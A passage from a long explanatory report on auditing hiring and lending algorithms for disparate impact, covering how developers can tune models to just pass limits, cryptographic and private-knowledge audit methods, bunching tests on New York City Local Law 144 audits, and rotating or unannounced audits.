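or zero if *B* is larger than *N*. Here *B* is the number of cases the auditor can check, and *s* is the number of people in the larger group. *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. It consists of the rejected members of the favoured group and the selected members of the other group.

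For the model that selects 450 of 1,000 people from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B, *N* is 550 + 350 = 900. If the auditor checks 400 cases, the gap could increase by (900 − 400)/1,000 = 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60.

This result assumes that the auditor uses all 400 checks on people whose decisions the company would want to reverse. A random sample of 200 people from each group would include only about 180 of these 900 people. The company could then reverse the other 720 decisions and increase the gap by 0.72. Verma and colleagues also point out that a sample chosen to prevent later changes may misrepresent the current gap, while one that measures the current gap well lets the company change more decisions later.

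The bound depends on the extreme assumptions that the company can build any model, including one that has memorised the audited answers, that it wants the largest possible gap, and that the auditor checks only once. A company that cares about accuracy has no reason to aim for a gap of 0.60 and would be more likely to go back to its untuned model, whose gap is 0.20.

The effects were much smaller when Verma and colleagues tried this with ordinary models. They searched for the most biased model that still gave the audited answers, using data on student performance, German credit and COMPAS. The increases were always below the theoretical bounds. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the company could hardly increase the gap once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases.

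Logistic regression is less flexible than a neural network because it gives each input a single weight, and changing a weight affects many people at once. On the student data, choosing cases close to the model's border between acceptance and rejection limited later changes better than choosing them at random, especially for neural networks. An auditor who wants to rely on these smaller figures needs to know what type of model the company uses and be sure that the company will not switch to another.

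The digest from an oblivious audit could also help to detect later changes. Suppose the company returns to its untuned model, which reverses 100 of the 2,000 committed decisions, or 5%. The auditor later submits 60 of those cases, chosen at random, through the public website, then retrieves the committed answers for the same cases and compares them. There is about a 95% chance that at least one decision will have changed. The company doesn't know which cases the auditor will choose, so it would have to preserve its answers to all 2,000. This works only if the company keeps the table available and the auditor can submit realistic applications without the company recognising them.

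### Private knowledge, certificates and monitoring

Check queries are one example of private knowledge, which is information about the correct answers that the developer doesn't know the auditor has. For instance, an auditor might have records of which borrowers repaid their loans. If a developer alters its answers to equalise two groups, it may have to approve people who defaulted or reject people who repaid. Godinot and colleagues cite work by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) showing that private knowledge can expose altered answers, as long as the developer doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. Verma and colleagues add that public knowledge doesn't give the same protection, so a well-known benchmark is a poor choice.

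A zero-knowledge proof shows an auditor that a computer has carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the data that went into it. The developer first sends a digest of its model, then proves that the model matching the digest has a gap within the limit on a specified set of cases. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model.

Godinot and colleagues summarise several versions that researchers have built. The version by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) proves that a developer followed a fair training procedure for a decision tree. The version by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) allows audits without revealing the model or the data. Franzese and colleagues (2025) produce certificates based on the cases a model receives after release. This last type is the most useful against later changes, because the other two can certify a model that the company then stops using.

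A certificate can be mathematically valid but still misleading if the developer supplies unrepresentative cases or records people's groups wrongly. The developer also has to run the proof software, which can take a lot of computing. Secure hardware can instead show which program ran on a machine, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

Monitoring after release can also detect that a model has changed, whatever the reason. Verma and colleagues suggest it only for future research and do not measure how well it works. The four approaches need different kinds of access.

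| Approach | What it can establish | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Whether the developer altered answers during the audit | A way to send cases, and known answers or outcomes that the developer doesn't know the auditor has | Does not cover later changes, and the knowledge loses value once it leaks |
| Oblivious audit | The gap in a set of committed answers, with a better chance of detecting altered ones | An agreed set of cases, check queries, and a developer willing to run the retrieval software | Weak for small groups unless the auditor has check queries in each |
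| Zero-knowledge certificate | That a particular model met the limit on particular data | A developer willing to run the proof software, and assurance that the data are sound | Computing cost, and a later switch of models unless the certificate covers live decisions |
| Monitoring after release | The gap in actual decisions | Continuing access to decisions and group membership, and outcomes for some measures | Detects harm only after it has happened |

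For most audits of hiring or lending, private knowledge and monitoring together are probably the best starting point. Neither requires the developer to adopt new cryptographic software, and together they cover the audit and the period after it. An oblivious audit is fairly easy to add if the auditor has the legal power to require it. Certificates make more sense when a developer has strong reasons to keep its model secret and has enough computing power to produce them. Unannounced audit dates would give a developer less time to prepare for any of these checks.

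If the developer supplies the monitoring records, it could alter those too. The auditor can check them by asking a random sample of applicants what decision they received. If the developer has falsified 5% of the records, 60 replies give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, though this chance may be different if applicants who reply differ from those who don't. People may also misremember, so the auditor should ask for a copy of the decision letter before treating a mismatch as evidence of fraud.

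## Looking for results piled up at the limit

If a vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.81, a regulator can't tell from that number whether the vendor tuned its model to pass, because some untuned models will have the same ratio. But if 200 vendors report their ratios, and 60 fall between 0.80 and 0.82 while almost none fall between 0.78 and 0.80, chance is a poor explanation. Economists call an excess of results just on the passing side of a limit "bunching", and they have a standard way to measure it.

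### How a bunching test works

The test compares the reported results with those the regulator would expect if the limit didn't exist.

1. Sort the results into narrow bands and count how many fall in each.
2. Set aside the bands next to the limit, where tuning may have changed the counts, and fit a smooth curve to the others.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many results the bands next to the limit would have held without it.
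4. Compare these estimates with the actual counts. Tuning should produce an excess just on the passing side and a shortage just on the failing side.

In this invented example, the regulator has the lowest impact ratio from each of several hundred audits. It fits the curve leaving out the two bands from 0.75 to 0.85.

| Lowest impact ratio | Expected from the curve | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
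| 0.65–0.70 | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| 0.70–0.75 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 50 | 24 | −26 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 60 | 87 | +27 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 70 | 71 | +1 |

A count of about 60 typically varies by about 8 through chance, so an excess of 27 is unlikely to be due to chance. The shortage is nearly the same size, which suggests that about 26 results moved from below the limit to above it. The test doesn't identify which results moved, but about 27 of the 87 just above the limit are surplus, so each of the 87 has roughly a 31% chance of being there because of the limit.

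Ito and Sallee (2018) applied the method to Japanese cars in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and the target dropped in steps at particular weights. Cars piled up just above those weights. Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of cars heavier to get easier targets, by 110 kg on average. When the government moved the steps, the pile-ups moved to the new weights, which rules out most explanations other than carmakers responding to the targets.

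Results bunch sharply at the limit only when developers can control the reported number. If a developer tunes a model to 0.80 on its own data and an auditor then draws 1,000 new people from each group, the measured ratio will typically be about 0.04 above or below 0.80. Results from many such models would form a broad hump around 0.80, with no shortage just below it. A sharp edge suggests that developers saw the audit data, chose it, or repeated the test until they passed.

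### The bias audits of Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has produced a public collection of impact ratios. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor measure the software's impact ratios every year, and must post a summary online. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5. Employers still have a reason to care about the four-fifths rule, because a plaintiff or a federal agency could use a low published ratio against them. (The federal part of this risk has probably shrunk since the EEOC moved to rescind its part of the Guidelines.)

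The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out two calculations. If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, then calculates impact ratios from each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. Auditors compare categories by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

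The scoring rate can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. In the earlier example of a convenient cutoff at 70, half of each group scored above the median, so an audit under this rule would report a ratio of 1.00. It would report the same ratio for an employer that interviews only people who score 90 or more, even though the ratio at that cutoff is 0.20.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the reason for the exclusion. In the department's own worked example, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio, and the lowest remaining one would be 0.806. There is a statistical justification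 for the exclusion, since selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

Employers also have some freedom in choosing the data. The rule requires records from actual use of the tool if there are enough for a "statistically significant" audit, but does not define that phrase. Otherwise the auditor may use test data and must explain where they came from. Several employers may pool their records. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own, but the rule sets no minimum share and does not limit the period or place the records come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, suspect that some published audits used data from outside the city. They sell auditing software and overstate the problem when they write that companies could use any data set.

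For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so themselves. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split.

### A published ratio of 0.81

PwC (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, published an audit completed on 21 May 2026. The firm had not yet started using the tool, so the auditor used its application records from June 2025 to early April 2026. The results by race or ethnicity, starting with the lowest ratio, were:

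| Category | Impact ratio | Selection rate | Selected | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.81 | 70.3% | 29,312 | 41,715 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.93 | 80.3% | 5,357 | 6,674 |
| Black or African American | 0.97 | 83.2% | 5,450 | 6,550 |
| White | 1.00 | 86.2% | 21,081 | 24,464 |
| Two or more races | 1.00 | 86.2% | 3,410 | 3,955 |

The lowest unrounded ratio in the audit is 0.808, for Asian women. It would have fallen below 0.8 if the tool had selected 118 fewer of the 17,531 Asian women. Because the tool selects most applicants, a ratio above 0.8 still allows a parity gap of 16 percentage points. If the tool had selected Asian applicants at the highest group's rate, about 6,650 more of them would have gone through.

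None of this is evidence that anyone tuned the tool. Some honest audits will produce a 0.81, and this one includes the counts needed to recalculate it. A regulator would need to know how many other audits had about the same result.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them vendors, and 11 known auditors. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The researchers have released their data and code.

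At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. When results by sex, by race and by the two combined are counted as separate sets, 23% of the sets contained such a ratio, and none of those were by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of the white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used records from real applicants and 16% used test data. They could not identify the source for the other 9%. One auditor had generated fake scores with a random number generator, which would tend to give every group a similar rate whatever the tool does. Some employers also appeared to report the same underlying results as each other without disclosing it, perhaps because they had pooled their data.

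In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors apparently chose the comparison group another way, for example by ignoring very small groups.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

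$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{known applicants}+\text{unknown}}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{\text{selected}+\text{unknown}}{\text{known applicants}+\text{unknown}}$$

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known members of a group, the highest selection rate for any group is 50%, and 50 more applicants are of unknown race. The reported ratio of the group's rate to the highest rate is 0.90. If all 50 belonged to the group, its selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, and its ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

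On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages measure how many ratios could have been below 0.8 given the audit data, not how many tools had low ratios.

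### A misquoted pair of figures

Writers often cite an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), for the claims that 5% of employers complied and that 96% of published audits passed. In the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each and found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%. But the employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and nobody knows how many of them the law covers. Each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance", since a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law.

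The 96% is harder to explain. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, and no number of reports out of 13 comes to 96%. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, so 98% of the ratios were at or above the threshold. Galdón-Clavell repeats both errors, giving the figures as shares of "covered employers" and of "published audits".

The 98% can be compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio, because the 98% is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two by sex, seven by race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The two teams also studied different samples, and the later one was much larger.

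### Four explanations for high ratios

Most published ratios are above 0.8, and there are at least four possible reasons. The tools may treat groups fairly evenly. Vendors may have tuned them to pass. Someone may have chosen favourable data. Or employers with poor results may not have published them.

There is some direct evidence of selective publication. Drawing on interviews by Groves and colleagues, Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the city's law would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much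 more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise against publishing. But employers don't withhold every audit with a low ratio, since about half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contained one.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the lowest ratios from many audits, with one important exception.

| Explanation | Expected pattern around 0.8 | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
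|---|---|---|
| Fair tools | Smooth, with most results well above 0.8 | Similar ratios in a new random sample of applicants |
| Tuning on the audit data | Excess just above 0.8 and a similar shortage just below | Earlier versions of the model with lower ratios |
| Choosing data until the tool passes | The same as for tuning | A lower ratio in a new random sample |
| Not publishing poor results | A shortage everywhere below 0.8, with no matching excess above | A list of all audits that employers commissioned |

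A bunching test can therefore help distinguish results that moved across the limit from results that disappeared. It can't show whether a vendor changed its model or its data, even though only a change to the model could have helped applicants. If several explanations apply at once, their patterns will overlap.

### Running the test on these audits

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test on the Local Law 144 audits. Gerchick and colleagues' data make one possible, but an analyst would have to prepare them carefully.

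Each audit should contribute only its lowest ratio, because that ratio determines whether the tool appears to pass. The analyst should recalculate it from the counts where possible, since rounding turns 0.796 into 0.80 and creates artificial piles. The analyst should count results that appear in several reports only once and leave out audits based on invented applicants. Very small groups should be treated separately, because a group of 17 people can have only 18 possible selection rates. The analyst should also repeat the test at 0.75 and 0.85. If results pile up there too, the cause is probably not the four-fifths rule.

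Even then, the sample is small. If the lowest ratios from 116 audits were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, each band 0.05 wide would hold about 12. The band just above 0.8 would need at least 18 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the test would detect only fairly widespread tuning. Removing duplicates would weaken the test further. Finding no bunching would be weak evidence about any individual vendor, and no evidence about employers that published no audit.

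The test would suit the Meta settlement better because there are a very large number of housing ads, each with its own variance. Fitting a smooth curve to the number of ads at variances further from the thresholds could have shown whether the surplus just below the thresholds was a pile-up.

### Enforcement since the Comptroller's review

Collecting more audits would require more employers to publish them, which depends partly on enforcement. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to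 the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits.) The city promised to track complaints, monitor whether employers repeat their audits every year, and consult its technology office. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The second refusal matters most for selective publication, because applicants are poorly placed to complain about an audit that an employer has hidden.

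Enforcement may become tougher. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to act more aggressively in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees.

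Other changes would make the published results easier to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to a central public collection and keep old versions available. The city could also expose selective publication by requiring auditors to register each audit when a client commissions it, before anyone knows the result. Some employers might then avoid commissioning audits, so the city would still have to look for employers that use these tools without an audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators run a small random sample of audited systems themselves to verify the data. These checks cost more than reading reports, but they could distinguish a tool that improved from one whose owner found data that gave a better result.

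## Changing the audit from one round to the next

New York's bias audits measure the same impact ratios every year, so a vendor that has been through one knows what the next will measure. Rotating audits change the sample, groups, measures or dates between rounds, which makes this knowledge less useful. These changes cost money and make trends harder to read, and they deter tuning only if the penalty for failing is large enough.

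### How a repeated test wears out

Each published result shows developers how their models do on the particular cases in the test and what the auditor never examines.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how much damage the first kind can do. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a simulated coin toss, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst trained on half the records and used the other half as a test set. The analyst checked every attribute on both halves and built a model from the 500 strongest of those that seemed to predict the label in both. The model appeared to be over 63% accurate on that test set but was no better than guessing on new data.

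The analyst consulted the test set 10,000 times, far more than an annual audit would. A reused sample for testing hiring models therefore becomes unreliable slowly, unless the auditor also lets developers retest. A chatbot's test questions can become unreliable after one round, because the developer has then seen them.

Using new test data doesn't hide what the audit measures. If five annual reports cover sex and race but never disability, a developer who has never seen the test cases can still infer that disability probably won't be tested, and leave a large disparity affecting disabled applicants uncorrected.

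### The reusable holdout

Using each test set once avoids the first problem but takes a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues designed a program, Thresholdout, that lets people reuse a hidden test set (a "holdout") safely. In a fairness audit it would work like this:

1. The developer measures something on its own data, such as a selection rate, and submits the question to the auditor's program.
2. The program makes the same measurement on the hidden set and compares the two results, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
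3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the program returns the developer's own figure. The developer learns only that the two were close.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden set's figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise limits how much the answers reveal about any one record. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth for the whole population, even if the developer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of records *n*, as long as the developer's own figures are badly wrong fewer than about *n*² times. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the safe number of questions grows only in proportion to *n* with ordinary reuse.

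These growth rates are a poor guide to how many records a small audit needs, because the proof also involves large constants. Suppose an auditor wants to answer 20 questions, with a 95% chance that every answer is within 5 percentage points, and to tolerate one badly wrong figure from the developer. The theorem requires about 9 million records. Drawing a separate random sample for each question would take about 27,000 in total. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than the proof requires, and the program still prevented overfitting. An auditor with 1,000 people per group could also use looser settings, but without the theorem's guarantee.

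### Four things an auditor can change

A new sample discourages developers from fitting a model to last year's cases. The only cost is collecting the new cases, which may be small if the auditor draws them from the latest applicants. A developer can still tune a model to just meet the limit on the announced measure and groups, since the gap it aims for is the same in any representative sample. Verma and colleagues showed that a new sample also doesn't stop the company from changing its model after the audit.

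Examining different groups each year discourages developers from leaving harm in place for groups that nobody measures. However, the auditor then has no yearly figure for most groups and may take several years to find a disparity in one of them. Rotating the groups also can't protect a group that is missing from the auditor's list.

Secondary measures matter when a developer can meet the main one without achieving its purpose. An auditor of housing ads could check reach in one year, cost per person in the next and total impressions in a third, so that a platform could not safely sacrifice any of them. Each extra measure needs its own data and limit, and adding measures does not fix a weakness they all share. If the auditor already knows of a loophole, closing it is better than checking it occasionally. Burnat and Davidson's method of scoring content by its worst version works even though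 the platform knows every detail. In a test using public examples of hate speech and invented detector scores, it reduced the harmful share of exposure from 47% to 17%.

Unannounced dates discourage a developer from behaving well only during the audit. Schools have changed their behavior around a known test date. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, compared punishments in 41,803 incidents for which schools suspended two students. Schools always tended to punish the lower-achieving student more harshly, but the difference grew substantially during the testing period, and only in tested grades. Figlio concludes that schools were using suspensions to change who took the test.

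*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates the same problem for firms that report on their own AI systems. A firm reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four of them. When the firm knows which four, it reports truthfully in those and overstates its result by 5 points in the other eight, and the auditor never catches it. The paper also tests two simple strategies, 30 times each, against four secret dates drawn at random. In the first, the firm always overstates, and the auditor catches it in every run, after 1.3 rounds on average. In the second, the firm guesses four dates and reports truthfully only then, and the auditor catches it after 2.1 rounds on average.

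The second firm had almost no chance of escaping detection, because it had to guess all four dates correctly from 495 possible sets. A firm that overstated in just one round would escape 67% of the time, and one that overstated in two rounds would escape 42% of the time. Secret dates therefore do more to limit how often a firm can cheat than to prevent cheating altogether.

They also don't help when a firm provides too little evidence. In the same simulation, a firm that cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 could overstate by 5 points even in audited rounds, because the auditor's allowance for error rose from 3.1 to 9.8 points. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this at the first audit, but would also flag firms that really have few cases. Secret dates mainly burden developers, who have to keep their records ready all year.

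### Announcing the test or keeping it uncertain

Economists have studied when keeping people uncertain about a test works better than announcing exactly what it will cover. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school tests to speed traps. Police who can watch only a few roads may announce which ones or keep drivers guessing. Secrecy makes drivers slow down everywhere if the fine is large enough to deter them despite the small chance of meeting the police. With a smaller fine, drivers who are kept guessing would speed on every road, so the police should announce the roads to make drivers slow down on those at least.

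A published list of exam topics is the equivalent of an announced road. For students who find learning hard, Lazear recommends announcing exactly what the test requires, because they would give up if they had to study the whole syllabus. Students who learn easily will study all of it if they don't know which part the test covers.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider uncertainty about the scoring instead. Their examples include US law schools, some of which cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score used in a ranking with published weights. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which one they find easier. The employer doesn't know this, but wants both tasks done. The employer could publish a contract that pays more for the task one type of worker finds harder, but workers who find that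 task easy would choose the same contract and do only that task. They prove that no set of simple published contracts gets both types of worker to do both tasks.

The employer can instead wait until the work is done and then toss a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of each as insurance. But the employer has to pay more to compensate for the risk, so uncertainty is not always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues show that some published contract is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Uncertainty is better, for example, when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

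Two of the conditions for uncertain scoring usually hold in a fairness audit. The developer knows better than the auditor which groups' results are easiest to improve, and the regulator wants every group within the limit rather than an excellent result for one. Another condition, that the developer dislikes risk, holds less consistently. A small vendor that would lose its main client after a failed audit has reason to be careful, while a large platform may treat a fine as an ordinary expense. The case for uncertain scoring is also weaker for very small groups, because their results are already noisy.

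An audit has a pass mark, whereas the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model earns a little more for each bit of extra effort. Lazear's speed trap is a closer match for choosing groups and dates. Even a developer that doesn't mind risk will comply if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of complying, so the size of the penalty usually determines whether it complies.

### Ten groups, three examined

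Suppose a limit applies to ten groups, and the auditor examines three of them each year, drawn at random. Bringing a group within the limit costs the developer $30,000 a year in lost accuracy. If the auditor always detects an unrepaired group that it examines, and the penalty is *P* for each one it finds, then leaving a group unrepaired costs 0.3*P* on average. The developer saves money by repairing every group if

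$$0.3\,P>30{,}000,\quad\text{that is, if } P>100{,}000$$

With a penalty of $90,000, the expected cost per unrepaired group is $27,000, and a developer that cares only about average cost will repair none of them. If the auditor announced the three groups in advance, the developer would repair those three. With a penalty of $110,000, the developer would repair all ten groups if the draw were secret, but still only three if the auditor announced them. This matches Lazear's result: the auditor gets more groups repaired by announcing them when the penalty is between $30,000 and $100,000, and by keeping the draw secret when it is higher.

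The result changes if the penalty is a single fine for failing the audit, no matter how many groups fail. The table compares the two kinds of penalty, including the cost of repairs.

| Groups left unrepaired | Chance that the audit finds at least one | Expected cost at $120,000 per failing group | Expected cost at $200,000 per failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 | 30% | $306,000 | $330,000 |
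| 2 | 53% | $312,000 | $347,000 |
| 5 | 92% | $330,000 | $333,000 |
| 10 | 100% | $360,000 | $200,000 |

Under the single fine, the cheapest choice is to repair nothing and pay every year. A developer that is almost certain to fail loses nothing by neglecting more groups. To make repairing all ten groups the cheaper choice, the fine would have to exceed the $300,000 cost of those repairs. A much smaller penalty per group would have the same effect.

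The penalty has to be larger when a group is expensive to repair or when the audit may miss a breach. If a group costs $90,000 to repair, its penalty has to exceed $300,000, and the auditor may not know which group it is. Examining small or difficult groups more often would help. If the auditor has to prove a breach, as in an earlier example, it may catch a gap of 0.12 only 23% of the time. The yearly risk of being caught then falls from 30% to about 7%, and the penalty would have to be about $435,000.

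*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same arithmetic for an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Perfect detection would raise the 32% only to 40%, and checking ten controls instead of eight would do the same. The better choice therefore depends on which is cheaper, although the book concludes that better detection matters more than having more auditors.

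Developers also have to know how likely an inspection is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that when inspection is hidden, people respond to the risk they believe they face. A developer that thinks the auditor examines one group in ten will risk getting caught unless the penalty exceeds $300,000. The auditor should therefore publish how many groups it will draw and keep secret only which ones.

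The rule should also fix how much auditors inspect. If they can decide this each year, a larger penalty may lead them to inspect less, because they expect developers to comply. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties", in which the larger penalty leaves compliance unchanged. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

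Each year, the auditor has to draw from all ten groups. If the auditor worked through the list without repeats, the developer would know that last year's three groups wouldn't be tested again this year.

Where the law caps the penalty below $100,000, the auditor could draw and announce three groups one year and a different three the next. Police sometimes use a similar approach. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random periods of unusually heavy monitoring can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

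### Fair notice, comparison over time and cost

A rotating audit doesn't need secret rules, which developers can reasonably object to. The auditor can publish the limit, every group and measure that it might examine, and the odds of each, and withhold only the selection for each round. A developer that meets the limit for everything on the list doesn't need to know the selection. It would be unfair to penalise a developer under a measure that was not on the list. However, some fairness measures conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, so the auditor must first check that a useful model can meet all the listed limits at once.

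Changing the test also makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. The auditor can keep a simple reference model and run it on every new sample to separate changes in the test from changes in the developer's model. If the gap for the developer's model rises from 0.09 to 0.12, and the gap for the reference model rises from 0.08 to 0.11 on the same samples, the applicants have probably changed more than the developer's model has. The reference model must use the same inputs as the developer's model, so this works better for loan applications than for video interviews.

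Small auditors may not be able to afford new data every year. They can still change the date and the groups, which mainly takes planning, and draw hiring samples from recent applicants. The reusable holdout offers some help because it could warn users when they are about to exhaust a data set, according to the press release *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015).

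For chatbots, an auditor could replace a third of the test questions each year. This costs a third as much as writing a new set, and it also shows when the old questions have stopped being a reliable test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10 of 2,000 old questions (0.5%) and 30 of 1,000 new ones of similar difficulty (3%). That difference is too large to be chance, so the developer has probably trained on the old questions. The auditor should then judge the chatbot on the new ones alone.

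### A fixed core and a changing part

Current rules mostly fix the timetable. Burnat and Davidson list the EU's duties for the largest online platforms, which include reports every six months and independent audits every year. India's data protection rules also require annual audits of some large data holders, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The evidence for changing the test comes from theory, simulation and other fields such as schools, and none of these studies observed an AI regulator that varied its audits. A rule-maker could keep the predictable audit and add a smaller changing part:

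1. Publish a core that stays the same: the main measure, its limit, the groups of greatest concern and a minimum sample size. Measure it every year on new cases, which gives a trend that outsiders can follow.
2. Publish a longer list of other groups and secondary measures, and state how many the auditor will draw each year. The same limits should apply whether or not the auditor draws them.
3. Draw at random after the developer has fixed its model. Deposit a digest of the draw with a third party beforehand, so that the auditor can later prove that it did not single out a developer.
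4. Add at least one unannounced check. If it falls in a random one of the 11 months without a scheduled audit, a developer that uses a worse model in all 11 is certain to face a check on it, but one that does so for a single month has only a 9% chance. More checks raise these odds and the cost in proportion.
5. Publish the draw and the results afterwards. If a result looks suspicious, examine that group in every round until the doubt is resolved. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, auditing every round after a suspicious gap halved the unaudited misreporting by a firm that always overstated, compared with checking every third round.
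6. Compare the core groups with the randomly drawn ones. If gaps in the core sit just under 0.10 and the others average 0.18, developers are still tuning only to what they know the auditor will measure. The rule-maker should then raise the penalty, draw more groups or move the neglected ones into the core.

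## Deciding what a narrow pass should lead to

Suppose an audit used a proper margin and a random sample, and the auditor is confident that the audited model is the one in use. The model only just passed, and the developer admits that it stopped tuning once the model met the limit. The regulator still has to decide whether to close the case, ask for more, or charge the developer for the remaining disparity.

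### Whether staying within the limit is enough

The developer's defenders argue that firms deserve fair notice of what they have to do. A published limit gives them that notice, and a firm that stays within it has done what was required. If a gap of 0.10 is too large, the rule-maker should lower the limit for everyone rather than blame the firms that relied on it. The defenders also argue that limits work by getting developers to tune their models. In the 800-place example, 56 people from group B get places only because the developer aimed at four-fifths. Limits can also push firms to look for fairer models they would otherwise have overlooked.

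Critics reply that a limit shows a regulator where to look first and does not excuse harm that a firm could easily have avoided. US law has mostly treated the four-fifths rule this way. Raghavan and Kim note that under the 1978 Guidelines, even a smaller difference could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant. They also cite federal appeals cases involving Chicago, Memphis and Boston for the point that a ratio above four-fifths does not automatically absolve an employer. In their view, passing an audit should not protect a firm from later questions, because immunity would reward firms for choosing test data that produce a pass. (New York's audit law leaves later discrimination claims open too.)

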